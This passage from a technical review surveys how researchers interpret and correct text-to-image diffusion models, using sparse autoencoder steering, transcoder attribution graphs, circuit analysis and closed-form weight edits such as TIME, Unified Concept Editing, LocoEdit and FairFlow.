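All three methods describe when a feature is active. Like a probe, they don't show that the model uses the feature to draw anything, so the next step is to change the feature.

### Steering with a feature

Researchers steer a picture by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. To change the style of a whole picture, Tinaz and colleagues add it at every grid position:

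$$\tilde x_{ij}=x_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,f_c$$

The strength $\beta_{ij}$ depends on how strong the features already are at that position, because no fixed strength worked well for every style. To move an object, the method adds the object's direction in one quarter of the picture and subtracts it everywhere else. Editing the list $z$ and passing it through the decoder instead would also replace the original activation with an imperfect reconstruction.

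The effect of steering depends on the denoising step at which it is applied. In the early steps, Tinaz and colleagues could control the composition, for instance by moving all the apples into the bottom right quarter. By the middle steps the composition was fixed, but they could still change the style. In the final steps, they could change only small details of texture. They could also predict roughly where each object would end up from the features active during the denoiser's first run, even though the model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable yet. An engineer who wants to move a misplaced scarf should therefore start with the first few steps.

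Shabalin and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, a fast diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. Steering often had the effect they expected from a feature's pictures, but only when the prompt was related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The researchers suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless they fit what the earlier layers have produced. Removing things was harder than adding them, as subtracting a feature took out only small details and required much more complex prompts. This is discouraging for correcting mistakes, because many of them involve something that shouldn't be in the picture.

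Steering at every step also caused visible flaws, so they steered only the first five of seven.

### Separating new content from inherited content

At a late step, even a correctly named redness feature may only reflect red that the unfinished picture already contained. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, try to remove this inherited part. They record one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during generation, predict each activation $a_i$ from the previous one with a linear formula, and keep what is left over:

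$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

They then train a single autoencoder on the first activation together with the five remainders, so each feature has a time course over the whole process. The linear prediction alone accounts for 67% of the variance at the later points, so most of what an engineer would find there carried over from earlier points.

To test the method, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation. By looking at the few features that changed most, they could tell when the switch had happened. The same comparison might show when red first reaches the fur, though only to within about ten steps. It could also miss this change, because the autoencoder accounts for 31% of the variance in the remainders. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the full activations does worse on the remainders, at 18%, but better on the activations themselves (58% against 47%).

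### Testing dictionaries and single features at scale

Xu and colleagues show that the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, how accurately it rebuilds the activations, can be badly misleading. They trained 150 autoencoders on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers of each, three types of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the input. One autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variance in its layer, yet only 1.5% of its features had been active in the last 256,000 image patches of training. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in at least 64 different pictures, the minimum for inclusion in the search index.

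Shabalin and colleagues had run into the same problem in FLUX and found a likely cause. Most of the variance in a FLUX layer lies along a few dozen directions, so an autoencoder can get a low error by describing those and ignoring the rest. More than 99% of their features were never or hardly ever active. When they rescaled the activations so that every direction had equal variance, that share fell below 30%. In D-Scope, subtracting the average activation also usually helped. So if an engineer can't find a feature for scarves, the autoencoder may be poorly trained, even if the model represents scarves well.

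Xu and colleagues then tested whether single features could make specific changes. They wrote 1,000 cases, combining 100 target concepts (colours, materials, patterns and so on) with ten contexts each. In some cases the prompt left the attribute open, and in others it named a competing one. For each case, another program outlined the object in the original picture, and they added the chosen feature's direction only inside that outline:

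$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

$M_p$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, $\hat u$ is the feature's direction, $\rho$ is the strength, and $R(t)$ is the typical size of an activation at step $t$. They used SigLIP 2 to score how much closer each change brought the outlined area to the target text, and separately measured how much the rest of the picture changed.

For comparison, they used a reference method that has more information. It generates a second picture from a prompt describing the desired result, then steers with the full difference between the activations of the two runs. The table shows how much of this method's gain a single feature achieved with the contrastive search:

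| Model | Best dictionary | Average of 15 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 86% | 79% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 78% | 69% |
| SANA (the slower model behind SANA-Sprint) | 86% | 82% |

That is impressive for one direction out of thousands, but the figures are somewhat inflated. Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for every case and reported the one with the highest score. They also used SigLIP 2 to choose the features, so the method may benefit from how that particular model represents "wooden" or "red".

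The best dictionary also changed the rest of the picture slightly more than the reference method did on both SANA models, and slightly less on Nitro. Generating a new picture from the target prompt changed the surroundings much more than the dictionary did, and more than twice as much on SANA-Sprint. Extra strength doesn't always help. In one example, doubling $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't raise the gain but nearly doubled the change outside the outline.

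For the red bunny, an engineer could outline the fur, search for "white fur" minus "fur", and steer only inside the outline to protect the scarf. That might well fix the picture, but it wouldn't explain why the fur was red, and the next picture would need a new outline.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for a quick measure of which dictionaries contain understandable features, using autoencoders trained on image-recognition networks. They had a program caption each part of a picture. A language model guessed a feature's concept from the captions and the feature's activations in five pictures, then used that guess to predict the feature's activations in other pictures. They scored each feature by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and checked the scores against people's judgments in a user study.

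The standard measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and how similar the dictionary's directions are, did not correlate with this score or with one another. The result may not carry over exactly to image generators, whose activations change from step to step. But together with D-Scope's 99.97% example, it is good reason to test a dictionary on its intended task and not to trust any single number.

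### From a feature to its causes

Suppose the engineer finds a redness feature that is active on the fur. To learn what activated it, they have to trace the computation back through earlier layers. A sparse autoencoder is poorly suited to this because it describes activations at only one point in the network. A feature's influence on later layers passes through *feedforward* networks, which process each position separately and apply a nonlinear function to thousands of neurons.

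Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, replace each feedforward network with a *transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the feedforward network's output from its input:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \text{FF}(x)\approx W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

Each transcoder feature has a direction that it responds to and a direction that it adds to the activations. The transcoder also receives the step number and uses it to rescale $x$. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for text and one for the picture in each of the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1 schnell. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, of which at most about 1% are active at any position.

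Next they choose a prompt, a step, a position and a target feature, and run the model once. They keep the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation layers at their values from that run. With those fixed, everything between one transcoder's features and the next is linear, so the target's value before its ReLU is a plain sum:

$$h^*=b+\sum_i z_i\,w_i+\text{(transcoder errors)}+\text{(inputs)}$$

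The term $z_iw_i$ is earlier feature $i$'s contribution to the target, calculated as its activation times its connection strength. If the target is a redness feature on the bunny's fur, a text feature for "red" with activation 4 and connection 0.5 would add 2, while one for "white" with activation 3 and connection −0.4 would subtract 1.2. If nothing else contributed, the total would be 0.8 and the fur would count as red.

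The contributing features have causes of their own, so the program repeats the calculation for the most influential ones, up to 1,000 times. The result is an *attribution graph*, a network of features with a positive or negative number on every connection. Mazur and colleagues then combine the entries for the same feature at different positions and discard the least influential parts. This typically leaves about 310 of more than 10,000 items for a target feature in the picture.

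Because the graphs come from a simplified version of the model, the researchers checked them against the original. They removed influential features from FLUX one at a time and compared the changes in other features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs that explain picture features and 0.55 for those that explain text features. The graphs are therefore a fair guide to which features matter, but any single connection may be wrong.

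### Correcting a colour that the model insists on

The most convincing repair in DifFRACT concerns objects that the model strongly associates with red. When the prompt is for a white stop sign, FLUX tends to draw a red one. In the graph for its redness feature, text features for red that are active on the words "stop sign" raise the feature's value more than features for white lower it.

Mazur and colleagues reversed the redness feature by multiplying its activation by −80, but this corrected only a minority of the pictures for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate. When they also reversed three text features from the graph in the same way, 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt came out in the requested colour.

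Changing four features might simply work better than changing one, so they also compared different ways of choosing the three companions. The comparison used eight prompts with 30 seeds each. A rater who didn't know which method had produced a picture judged the results, shown here in percent:

| How they chose the three companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
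| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| No companions, redness feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most different from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the redness feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

Features chosen using the graph did only slightly better than features chosen by a simpler method, which picks those that are often active together. The 5.4-point difference in correct colours isn't statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model rated the same pictures, that gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. The results were clearer on FLUX.1 dev, a slower version of the model. Among pictures that had been red without intervention, the graph's features corrected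 81.9% and destroyed 7.2% of the objects, while the simpler method corrected 62.7% and destroyed 31.3%. The graph's features also did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they destroyed a third of the objects.

For one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", intervening on the graph's features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures. Mazur and colleagues suggest that colour is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so removing the association with red removes the fruit too.

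Multiplying the activations by −80 pushes them far in the opposite direction, so the corrected pictures don't show that the features' normal activity caused the mistake. Setting the features to zero would test that better.

### Other interventions that raters judged blind

Mazur and colleagues ran ten such experiments, in which people compared pairs of pictures without knowing the intervention. Three people rated each pair in five of the experiments, and one person did in the others. Four of the results illustrate what graphs can add:

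| Intervention | Result | Comparison | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the text features for "cat" in the first two of four steps | Cat gone in 72.2% | Last two steps: 0% | 3 |
| On dog prompts, reverse the dog features and a feature that holds back cats | Cat appears in 36.1% | Dog features alone: 2.8% | 3 |
| Strengthen "right" and reverse "left" | Red object on the right in 85% | "Left" alone: 39% | 3 |
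| Reverse the earlier of two features for reflections | Water or mirror intact in 86.4% of pictures that lost the reflection | Later feature: 37.5% | 1 |

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 picture features at each of the four steps. On average, text features and other text sources supplied 90% of the total influence at the first step and 5% at the last. This timing agrees with what Tinaz and colleagues found in a U-Net. The text's influence falls more slowly in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it was still about 36% of the total at a comparable late point, so the best time to intervene probably differs between models.

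An ordinary search would miss a feature that suppresses cats, because it is active on the word "dog" and an engineer looking for cat-related features would have no reason to examine it. Reversing this feature alone never produced a cat, as expected from the graph, because the dog features were still in place. The joint intervention used weaker settings than the others, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

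The change to "left" and "right" worked at a strength setting of 10, but at 3 it almost never changed the layout, and at 30 it ruined 59 of 80 pictures.

Ratings can also depend on the rater. Mazur and colleagues reversed features for baseball-related words, such as "batter" and "glove", on prompts for a baseball bat. Human raters judged that in 87.5% of the results, the bat had kept its shape but lost its identity and looked like a plain stick. A vision-language model gave the same rating to only 37.5%, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats.

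### Diagnosing colour leakage, miscounting and negation

DifFRACT also applies its graphs to three mistakes that engineers often encounter. The evidence here is weaker because each experiment had only one human rater.

*Colour leakage* is the red-fur problem, in which a colour spreads to the wrong object. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for blueness contained a few red text features, which had between a tenth and a hundredth of the main features' influence. Mazur and colleagues amplified these red features on 16 prompts with a red and a blue object. The blue object turned red in 25% of the pictures, but in 62.5% the surroundings turned red instead.

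This experiment produced the mistake on purpose and didn't repair a natural one. It shows that the red features can colour the wrong object when they are 30 times stronger than usual. To show that they also cause ordinary leakage, an engineer would have to collect pictures in which the cup came out red without any intervention, weaken the same features and see whether the cup turned blue.

For *miscounting*, Mazur and colleagues found a picture feature that responds to there being several objects. It was about equally active for three apples and for five, so it doesn't represent an exact number. The text features were also vague. "Three apples" mainly activated a feature for three, but "five apples" activated features for every number from two to eight. They then amplified the features for different numbers on prompts that asked for five objects:

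| Amplified number | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

A larger number always produced more objects than a smaller one, but strengthening "five" made the count less accurate, so this obvious way to correct miscounting doesn't work.

*Negation* gave the clearest contrast. For prompts like "a room without a cat", some text features for emptiness respond to "without". Amplifying them raised the share of pictures with no cat from 8.75% to only 12.5%, while reversing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the information about emptiness is present in the text but doesn't reach the picture. They may instead have amplified the wrong features, since the model might not use a feature for empty rooms to leave out a cat. The successful repair is roughly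 equivalent to deleting "cat" from the prompt, which a prompt rewriter could do without any knowledge of the network.

They also failed to make the model draw a bicycle with square wheels. Reversing the features for roundness had no effect, and amplifying picture features for angular shapes made the model draw square outlines around the wheels, which stayed round.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

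Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step. If the fur is red over a wide area and several redness features are active, the engineer has to choose one and hope it is representative. A graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, so tracing one feature in 100 bad pictures would take nearly three days.

A large part of the computation also remains unexplained. For picture features, earlier features account for an average of 46% of the quantity the graph is meant to explain. Another 30% is error, either because the transcoders are inaccurate or because the program stopped before tracing everything. The explained share is higher for text features, at 84%.

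The frozen attention weights matter most for colour leakage. A graph can show that information about red moved from the text to the fur, but not why the fur attended to the word "red", so it misses the cause if the mistake lies in the attention itself.

FLUX also has 41 blocks after the 16 that Mazur and colleagues modelled. Those blocks still run, so the tests on finished pictures include their effects, but a mistake that begins in them won't appear in any graph. Extending the method to the last 38 blocks would take at least 38 more transcoders, which was beyond the team's computing budget.

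Finally, the examples came from an exploratory search. Mazur and colleagues looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and pursued those that gave them a testable idea. They chose these graphs before knowing whether the interventions would work, which limits selection bias. But the results don't show how often an engineer who starts from a particular complaint would find a useful graph.

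### Different circuits with similar accuracy

An engineer who traces the circuit for a task in one model may not find the same circuit in others, and so may not be able to reuse that work. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) give a reason for this caution in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 simple pictures of a red shape and a blue shape, with captions such as "red square is above blue circle". The models had the same design but different text encoders. One used T5. Another gave each word a fixed random vector and added only the word's position in the sentence, so the vector for "circle" contained nothing about the other words.

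Both models learned the task well, but in different ways. With random vectors, the model developed two specialised attention heads. One reads the relation word and marks the part of the canvas where the first object belongs, such as the upper part for "above". The other finds the marked area and draws the right shape there. Blocking the first head's access to the relation words cut layout accuracy from 67% to 33%, and blocking the second head's access to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%.

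T5 mixes information between words before the denoiser receives their vectors, so the vector for "circle" already reflects "above". The model trained with T5 uses that vector for both the shape and its position. Hiding the relation word from the denoiser had little effect, but hiding the second shape word cut accuracy for shapes and layout by 50%.

The models also reacted differently to a trivial change of wording. The table gives the share of pictures with the correct layout, including for a third model trained with CLIP's text encoder:

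| Text encoder | "red square is above blue circle" | "red square is above *the* blue circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% |

Wang and colleagues traced the T5 model's failure to the vector for the second shape. Adding "the" shifts this vector in a direction that the denoiser treats as a spatial relation. Over prompts covering all eight relations, the first object was an average of 34 pixels to the left of the second with "the", on a canvas 128 pixels wide, compared with close to zero without it.

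They attribute the fragility to the model's reliance on one word for everything. But the CLIP model also gets the relation mainly from the second shape word, and it still works well with "the". So the circuit alone evidently doesn't determine a model's robustness. How far the encoder's vectors move when the wording changes probably matters too.

Knowing the circuit did allow a precise intervention. In the T5 model, Wang and colleagues subtracted the "lower left" part from the second shape's vector and added three times the "lower right" part. The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. The same edit would not work in the model with random vectors, because the vector for a shape doesn't contain the relation.

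The method is harder to apply to a released model. PixArt-Sigma, which has a similar design, generated the correct objects and layout with any regularity for only 8 of 30 object pairs. For its most reliable prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation words, with some in the nouns. This only partly matches the small T5 model, so an engineer working on PixArt-Sigma would have to trace its circuit separately.

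## Correcting a mistake by editing the weights held responsible

Editing the weights changes the model once, and the correction then applies to every prompt and seed, whereas steering requires an intervention each time the model generates an image. The fastest edits use a formula, take less than a second, and require no further training.

Such edits suit mistakes tied to a particular word, such as an outdated president or a stereotype about a profession. They are a poor fit for the bunny with red fur, where the model has put the right colour in the wrong place. Changing what "red" or "bunny" stands for would affect every other picture of a red thing or a bunny.

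### Changing what a word stands for

Each cross-attention layer in a U-Net multiplies the text vectors by one matrix to get keys and by another to get values. Neither matrix depends on the picture or the step, so an edit to them affects a word the same way throughout the process. For this reason, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) chose to edit these matrices in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

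The TIME method starts from a prompt that leaves something open, such as "a pack of roses", and one that specifies it, such as "a pack of blue roses". In the longer prompt, CLIP's vector for "roses" contains some information about the color blue. TIME edits the matrices that turn word vectors into keys and values, so that the vector for "roses" from the shorter prompt produces the keys and values that the vector from the longer prompt produced before the edit. The prompt "a vase of roses" then produces images of blue roses too. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these matrices make up 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters, and editing all of them takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

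Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 test cases and kept the 104 in which the unedited model could reliably draw the desired result when asked for it. Each case had five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring prompts that shouldn't. After an edit that makes dogs green, for example, a puppy should be green but a cat should not. CLIP judged which description each picture matched better:

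| Pictures that match the intended description | Unedited | One edit at a time | 82 edits at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 10.5% | 88.1% | 89% |
| Related prompts | 12.3% | 69.0% | 75% |
| Neighbouring prompts, which should not change | 90.1% | 68.3% | 47% |

A single edit therefore spoils about a fifth of the pictures of neighbouring things, and after 82 edits more than half of those pictures are wrong. Training the text encoder towards the same goal was worse, because it took ten minutes, protected neighbouring things less well and often produced incoherent pictures.

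TIME also can't teach a model to draw anything new. Its edits were more likely to succeed when the unedited model could already draw the intended result well from an explicit prompt (a correlation of 0.73). For example, if a model can't draw a bicycle with square wheels, redirecting the word "bicycle" won't help.

### Deriving an edit that protects chosen concepts

TIME limits the damage by penalising any change to a matrix, whichever concepts the change affects. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the engineer list the concepts to protect. Write $W_0$ for the original matrix, $c$ for the vector of a concept to change, $v$ for its new output and $p$ for the vector of a concept to preserve. The new matrix $W$ should send each $c$ to its $v$ and leave the output for each $p$ as it was, so it minimises

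$$\sum_c\|Wc-v\|^2+\sum_p\|Wp-W_0p\|^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero. Dropping a factor of 2, this gives

$$\sum_c(Wc-v)\,c^\top+\sum_p(Wp-W_0p)\,p^\top=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on the left gives

$$W\Big(\sum_c cc^\top+\sum_p pp^\top\Big)=\sum_c vc^\top+\sum_p W_0\,pp^\top$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the answer:

$$W=\Big(\sum_c vc^\top+\sum_p W_0\,pp^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_c cc^\top+\sum_p pp^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

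The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space. Each vector adds at most one dimension, so text vectors of 768 numbers need at least 768 entries on the two lists. Gandikota and colleagues make sure of this by adding 768 artificial vectors to the protected list, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If these are the only protected vectors and each term has weight $\lambda$, their products $pp^\top$ add up to $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula then becomes TIME's:

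$$W=\Big(\sum_c vc^\top+\lambda W_0\Big)\Big(\sum_c cc^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps $W$ closer to the original, which protects other concepts but weakens the edit.

### Why an unlisted concept moves

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula leaves unprotected. Let $W_0$ be the identity, so that every vector is its own output. The engineer wants to send $c=(1,0)$ to $v=(0,1)$ and preserve $p=(0.6,0.8)$. These two vectors already span the plane, so the formula works without artificial ones:

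$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit does exactly what the engineer asked, since $W$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ to itself. But suppose the model also uses $(0.8,0.6)$ for a concept that the engineer didn't list. The edit sends this vector to $(0.45,0.95)$, a shift of about half its length, even though $(0.8,0.6)$ is very similar to the protected concept (their cosine similarity is 0.96). In this example, the edit shifts every vector that isn't a multiple of $p$.

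But protecting $p$ does help. With $\lambda=0.1$ and TIME's formula, which doesn't protect $p$, the edited concept moves to about $(0.09,0.91)$, most of the way to its target. The concept at $p$ moves to $(0.05,1.35)$, and the unlisted one to $(0.07,1.33)$, about twice as far as before.

To write a good list, the engineer must know which other concepts share a direction with the edited one. If $c$ is one painter's style and $p$ another's, the unlisted vector might belong to a third painter who resembles both. Nobody has a complete inventory of such overlaps, but a long list can partly compensate. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists' styles and found that protecting at least 500 others left artists on neither list almost unaffected.

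### Stereotypes, styles and objects

The same kind of interference appears when engineers correct stereotypes. Orgad and colleagues used TIME on 35 professions, aiming for equal numbers of men and women. They measured each profession's deviation as $|F-50|/50$, where $F$ is the percentage of women. The average deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.28 when each profession had its own edited model, but only to 0.48 when one edited model covered all the professions.

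The share of women in pictures of CEOs rose from 4% to 35.2%, but the correction overshot for teachers, where the share fell from 84.8% to 35.2%. Editing the model to show more female software developers also made it show more female CEOs. An edit to one profession most affected others with the same stereotype, presumably because their vectors share a direction.

Unified Concept Editing deals with this by adjusting the professions gradually. The new output for a profession is

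$$v=W_0\,(c+\alpha_1a_1+\alpha_2a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the vectors for "male" and "female". The program generates pictures, has CLIP count the men and women, adjusts the two $\alpha$'s and repeats. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the target, it joins the protected list, so that later edits disturb it less.

Over the same set of professions, this reduced the average deviation from 0.67 to 0.22, while TIME reduced it to 0.44. (The starting value differs from the one in TIME's own test, which used other prompts.) But some nearly balanced professions got worse, such as counsellors, whose deviation rose from 0.06 to 0.40. The edits and the evaluation also both relied on CLIP, so any systematic error in how it classifies people would go unnoticed.

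Balancing single words doesn't guarantee balanced phrases either. In the original model, "person" gave 50 men in 100 pictures, but "successful person" gave 88.

To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues send the artist's name to the output for a general word such as "art". They tested how many styles one model could lose by erasing some artists from a list of 1,000 and protecting the rest. The CLIP scores below are for ordinary captions. FID measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better:

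| Styles erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model still works after 100 erasures but has collapsed by 500. The list of protected items shrinks as the list of erased items grows, so weaker protection may explain part of the collapse.

Erasing everyday objects did less damage, probably because objects such as French horns and parachutes have much less in common than two Impressionists do. The engineers erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, an image classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 2.6% after. It recognised the other nine kinds as well as before, although the engineers hadn't listed them for protection. The edit was weakest for garbage trucks, which the classifier still recognised in 14.8% of pictures.

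### Editing only the located layers

TIME and Unified Concept Editing change every cross-attention layer. Two other methods use the locations found by causal tracing and LocoGen to change much less of the model.

Causal tracing had pointed to the first self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Basu, Zhao and colleagues therefore built Diff-QuickFix, which edits only the matrix in that layer that converts the result of attention into the layer's output. It solves the same least-squares problem as TIME, but $c$ is the result of attention at the last token of the phrase to change, and $v$ is the layer's original output for a replacement phrase. The edit takes under a second, which is about a thousand times faster than fine-tuning the denoiser.

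One experiment tested whether the method could update facts such as who the US president is. After the edit, the pictures' similarity to a caption with the outdated answer, Donald Trump, fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while their similarity to a caption with the correct answer at the time, Joe Biden, rose from 0.22 to 0.29. That edit would be a mistake today, so somebody has to keep track of such edits after making them.

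For styles and objects, Diff-QuickFix lowered CLIP similarity scores about as much as fine-tuning did. It could remove ten concepts at once with similar results, and in a further test it removed 50 artists' styles. But these results are averages, so they don't show how often the correction worked.

LocoEdit, by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, changes the key and value matrices only in the few cross-attention layers that LocoGen selects. It removes artists' styles, turns trademarked characters into generic ones (Snoopy into an ordinary dog) and updates facts. Style edits had a larger effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its offshoot OpenJourney than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, while factual updates worked about equally well in all four.

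On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit did better than Diff-QuickFix on facts, about as well on styles and slightly worse on objects. It also affected unrelated prompts less. On 320 ordinary captions, the CLIP score was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after LocoEdit removed a style and 29.61 after Diff-QuickFix did.

LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd. The edited model produced images that had little to do with the prompt. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, in which each token's representation can include information from every other token. LocoEdit changes the output for only the last token of a phrase such as "Van Gogh", but in T5 other tokens also carry information about the artist. Changing the output for all of them might destroy too much other information.

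This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because CLIP also spreads information to the end marker and the padding. LocoEdit may work with CLIP because those later vectors point in similar directions to the edited one and move along with it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### What joint attention changes

All these formulas need a fixed vector $c$ for the concept. Models with cross-attention provide one, including both U-Nets and diffusion transformers such as PixArt-α. However, PixArt-α uses T5, so it may have the same problem as DeepFloyd.

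In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, joint attention keeps changing the vector for a word such as "doctor" as the picture develops, so the weight-editing formula has no fixed vector to use. An engineer could run the model many times, collect examples of this vector and use them in the formula, but would have to do the same for every protected concept. The resulting edit would fit the collected examples but might fail on a new seed.

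Editing is also difficult because text tokens and picture patches pass through the same matrices in the last 38 of FLUX's 57 blocks. Changing those matrices to alter how the model handles a word would also alter how it processes the picture. The remaining options are to edit the text encoder, to edit the entrance to the first block, where the text vectors haven't yet mixed with the picture, or to use a method that doesn't rely on a fixed text vector.

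### FairFlow and stereotypes in diffusion transformers

*FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) avoids these obstacles by leaving the weights unchanged. The team first looked for the layers that determine a person's apparent gender and race in FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They used pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but different groups, and generated both pictures with the same seed. They then copied one layer's output for the picture patches from the second run into the first, during roughly the first third of generation, and measured how closely the result resembled the second picture.

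In FLUX, layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out. The peaks were less distinct in Stable Diffusion 3, so the researchers chose six high-scoring layers (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22). They inferred from the attention patterns that early layers lay out the picture, middle layers bring in the attribute from the text, and late layers spread it across the image. But the similarity measure compares whole pictures, so a layer that mainly controls pose or lighting could also score well.

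The researchers also found that the picture influences the text. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors for a neutral prompt soon became more like those for a prompt that stated the stereotype. When the researchers steered only the picture patches, the text vectors became less like them. So an engineer who neutralises the prompt before generation may see the stereotype return through the picture.

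FairFlow learns one vector for each attribute and chosen layer. During training, it adjusts the vectors so that a picture for one prompt in a pair develops like the picture for the other, with a penalty on long vectors so that they don't also pick up changes in background or lighting. When the model runs, FairFlow adds the vector $u_l$ to the patch activations $h_l$ at layer $l$ and restores their original length:

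$$\hat h_l=h_l+\alpha u_l,\qquad \tilde h_l=\frac{\|h_l\|}{\|\hat h_l\|}\,\hat h_l$$

FairFlow applies its vectors only early in the image generation process. The operator sets the mix of people by choosing how often to apply each vector. The model's own tendency remains, and FairFlow overrides it separately for each picture.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained the vectors on 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others, with six seeds each. Their fairness score is 0 if every picture shows the same group and 1 if all groups appear equally often:

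| Model | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev, original | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| FLUX.1 dev with FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

For two groups, a score of 0.084 corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4, and 0.600 to a split of 70 to 30. The improvement is large, but the split is still some way from even. Picture quality fell slightly in most tests and more noticeably when FairFlow changed gender and race together in Stable Diffusion 3. The extra computation took 0.056 seconds per picture.

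One of the methods they compared, BiasNeuron, changes weights in neurons that its designers identified as sensitive to bias. Averaged over the three tests, it raised FLUX's fairness score only from 0.128 to 0.248 and slightly lowered Stable Diffusion 3's, from 0.148 to 0.137. Although the developers of a rival method ran this comparison, the results give little reason to expect that editing the weights held responsible for a mistake will transfer easily to these models.

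### Whether finding the location helps

Research on language models has cast doubt on the assumption that an edit works best where the model stores the concept. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers where causal tracing located a fact with the layers where an edit could change it. Edits often worked well in layers other than the ones tracing identified, and the tracing results did not help in choosing which layer to edit when replacing a fact. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to an edit's success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

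Causal tracing shows where a fact can be restored, but an edit only has to override the fact somewhere before the output. Editing a layer that played little part in storing the fact may therefore work well.

Diff-QuickFix provides the clearest evidence for localisation in image models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to each of the text encoder's 12 self-attention layers. Editing the first layer, which tracing had identified, removed styles and objects and updated facts, while editing any of the other 11 barely changed the pictures.

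The location of the edit clearly mattered here, but the first layer may be special for a simpler reason. Each layer adds its result to a running total that carries earlier information forward. By the second layer, the artist's name has already started to spread to later tokens, and editing one matrix can't undo that. An engineer might therefore have chosen the first layer without any tracing.

Edits to U-Nets can evidently work without localisation, since TIME and Unified Concept Editing change all the cross-attention layers and often succeed. Localisation might still reduce side effects or make some edits work that would otherwise fail. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues show pictures in which updating every layer gets an object or fact wrong and LocoEdit gets it right, but these examples are their only support for the comparison.

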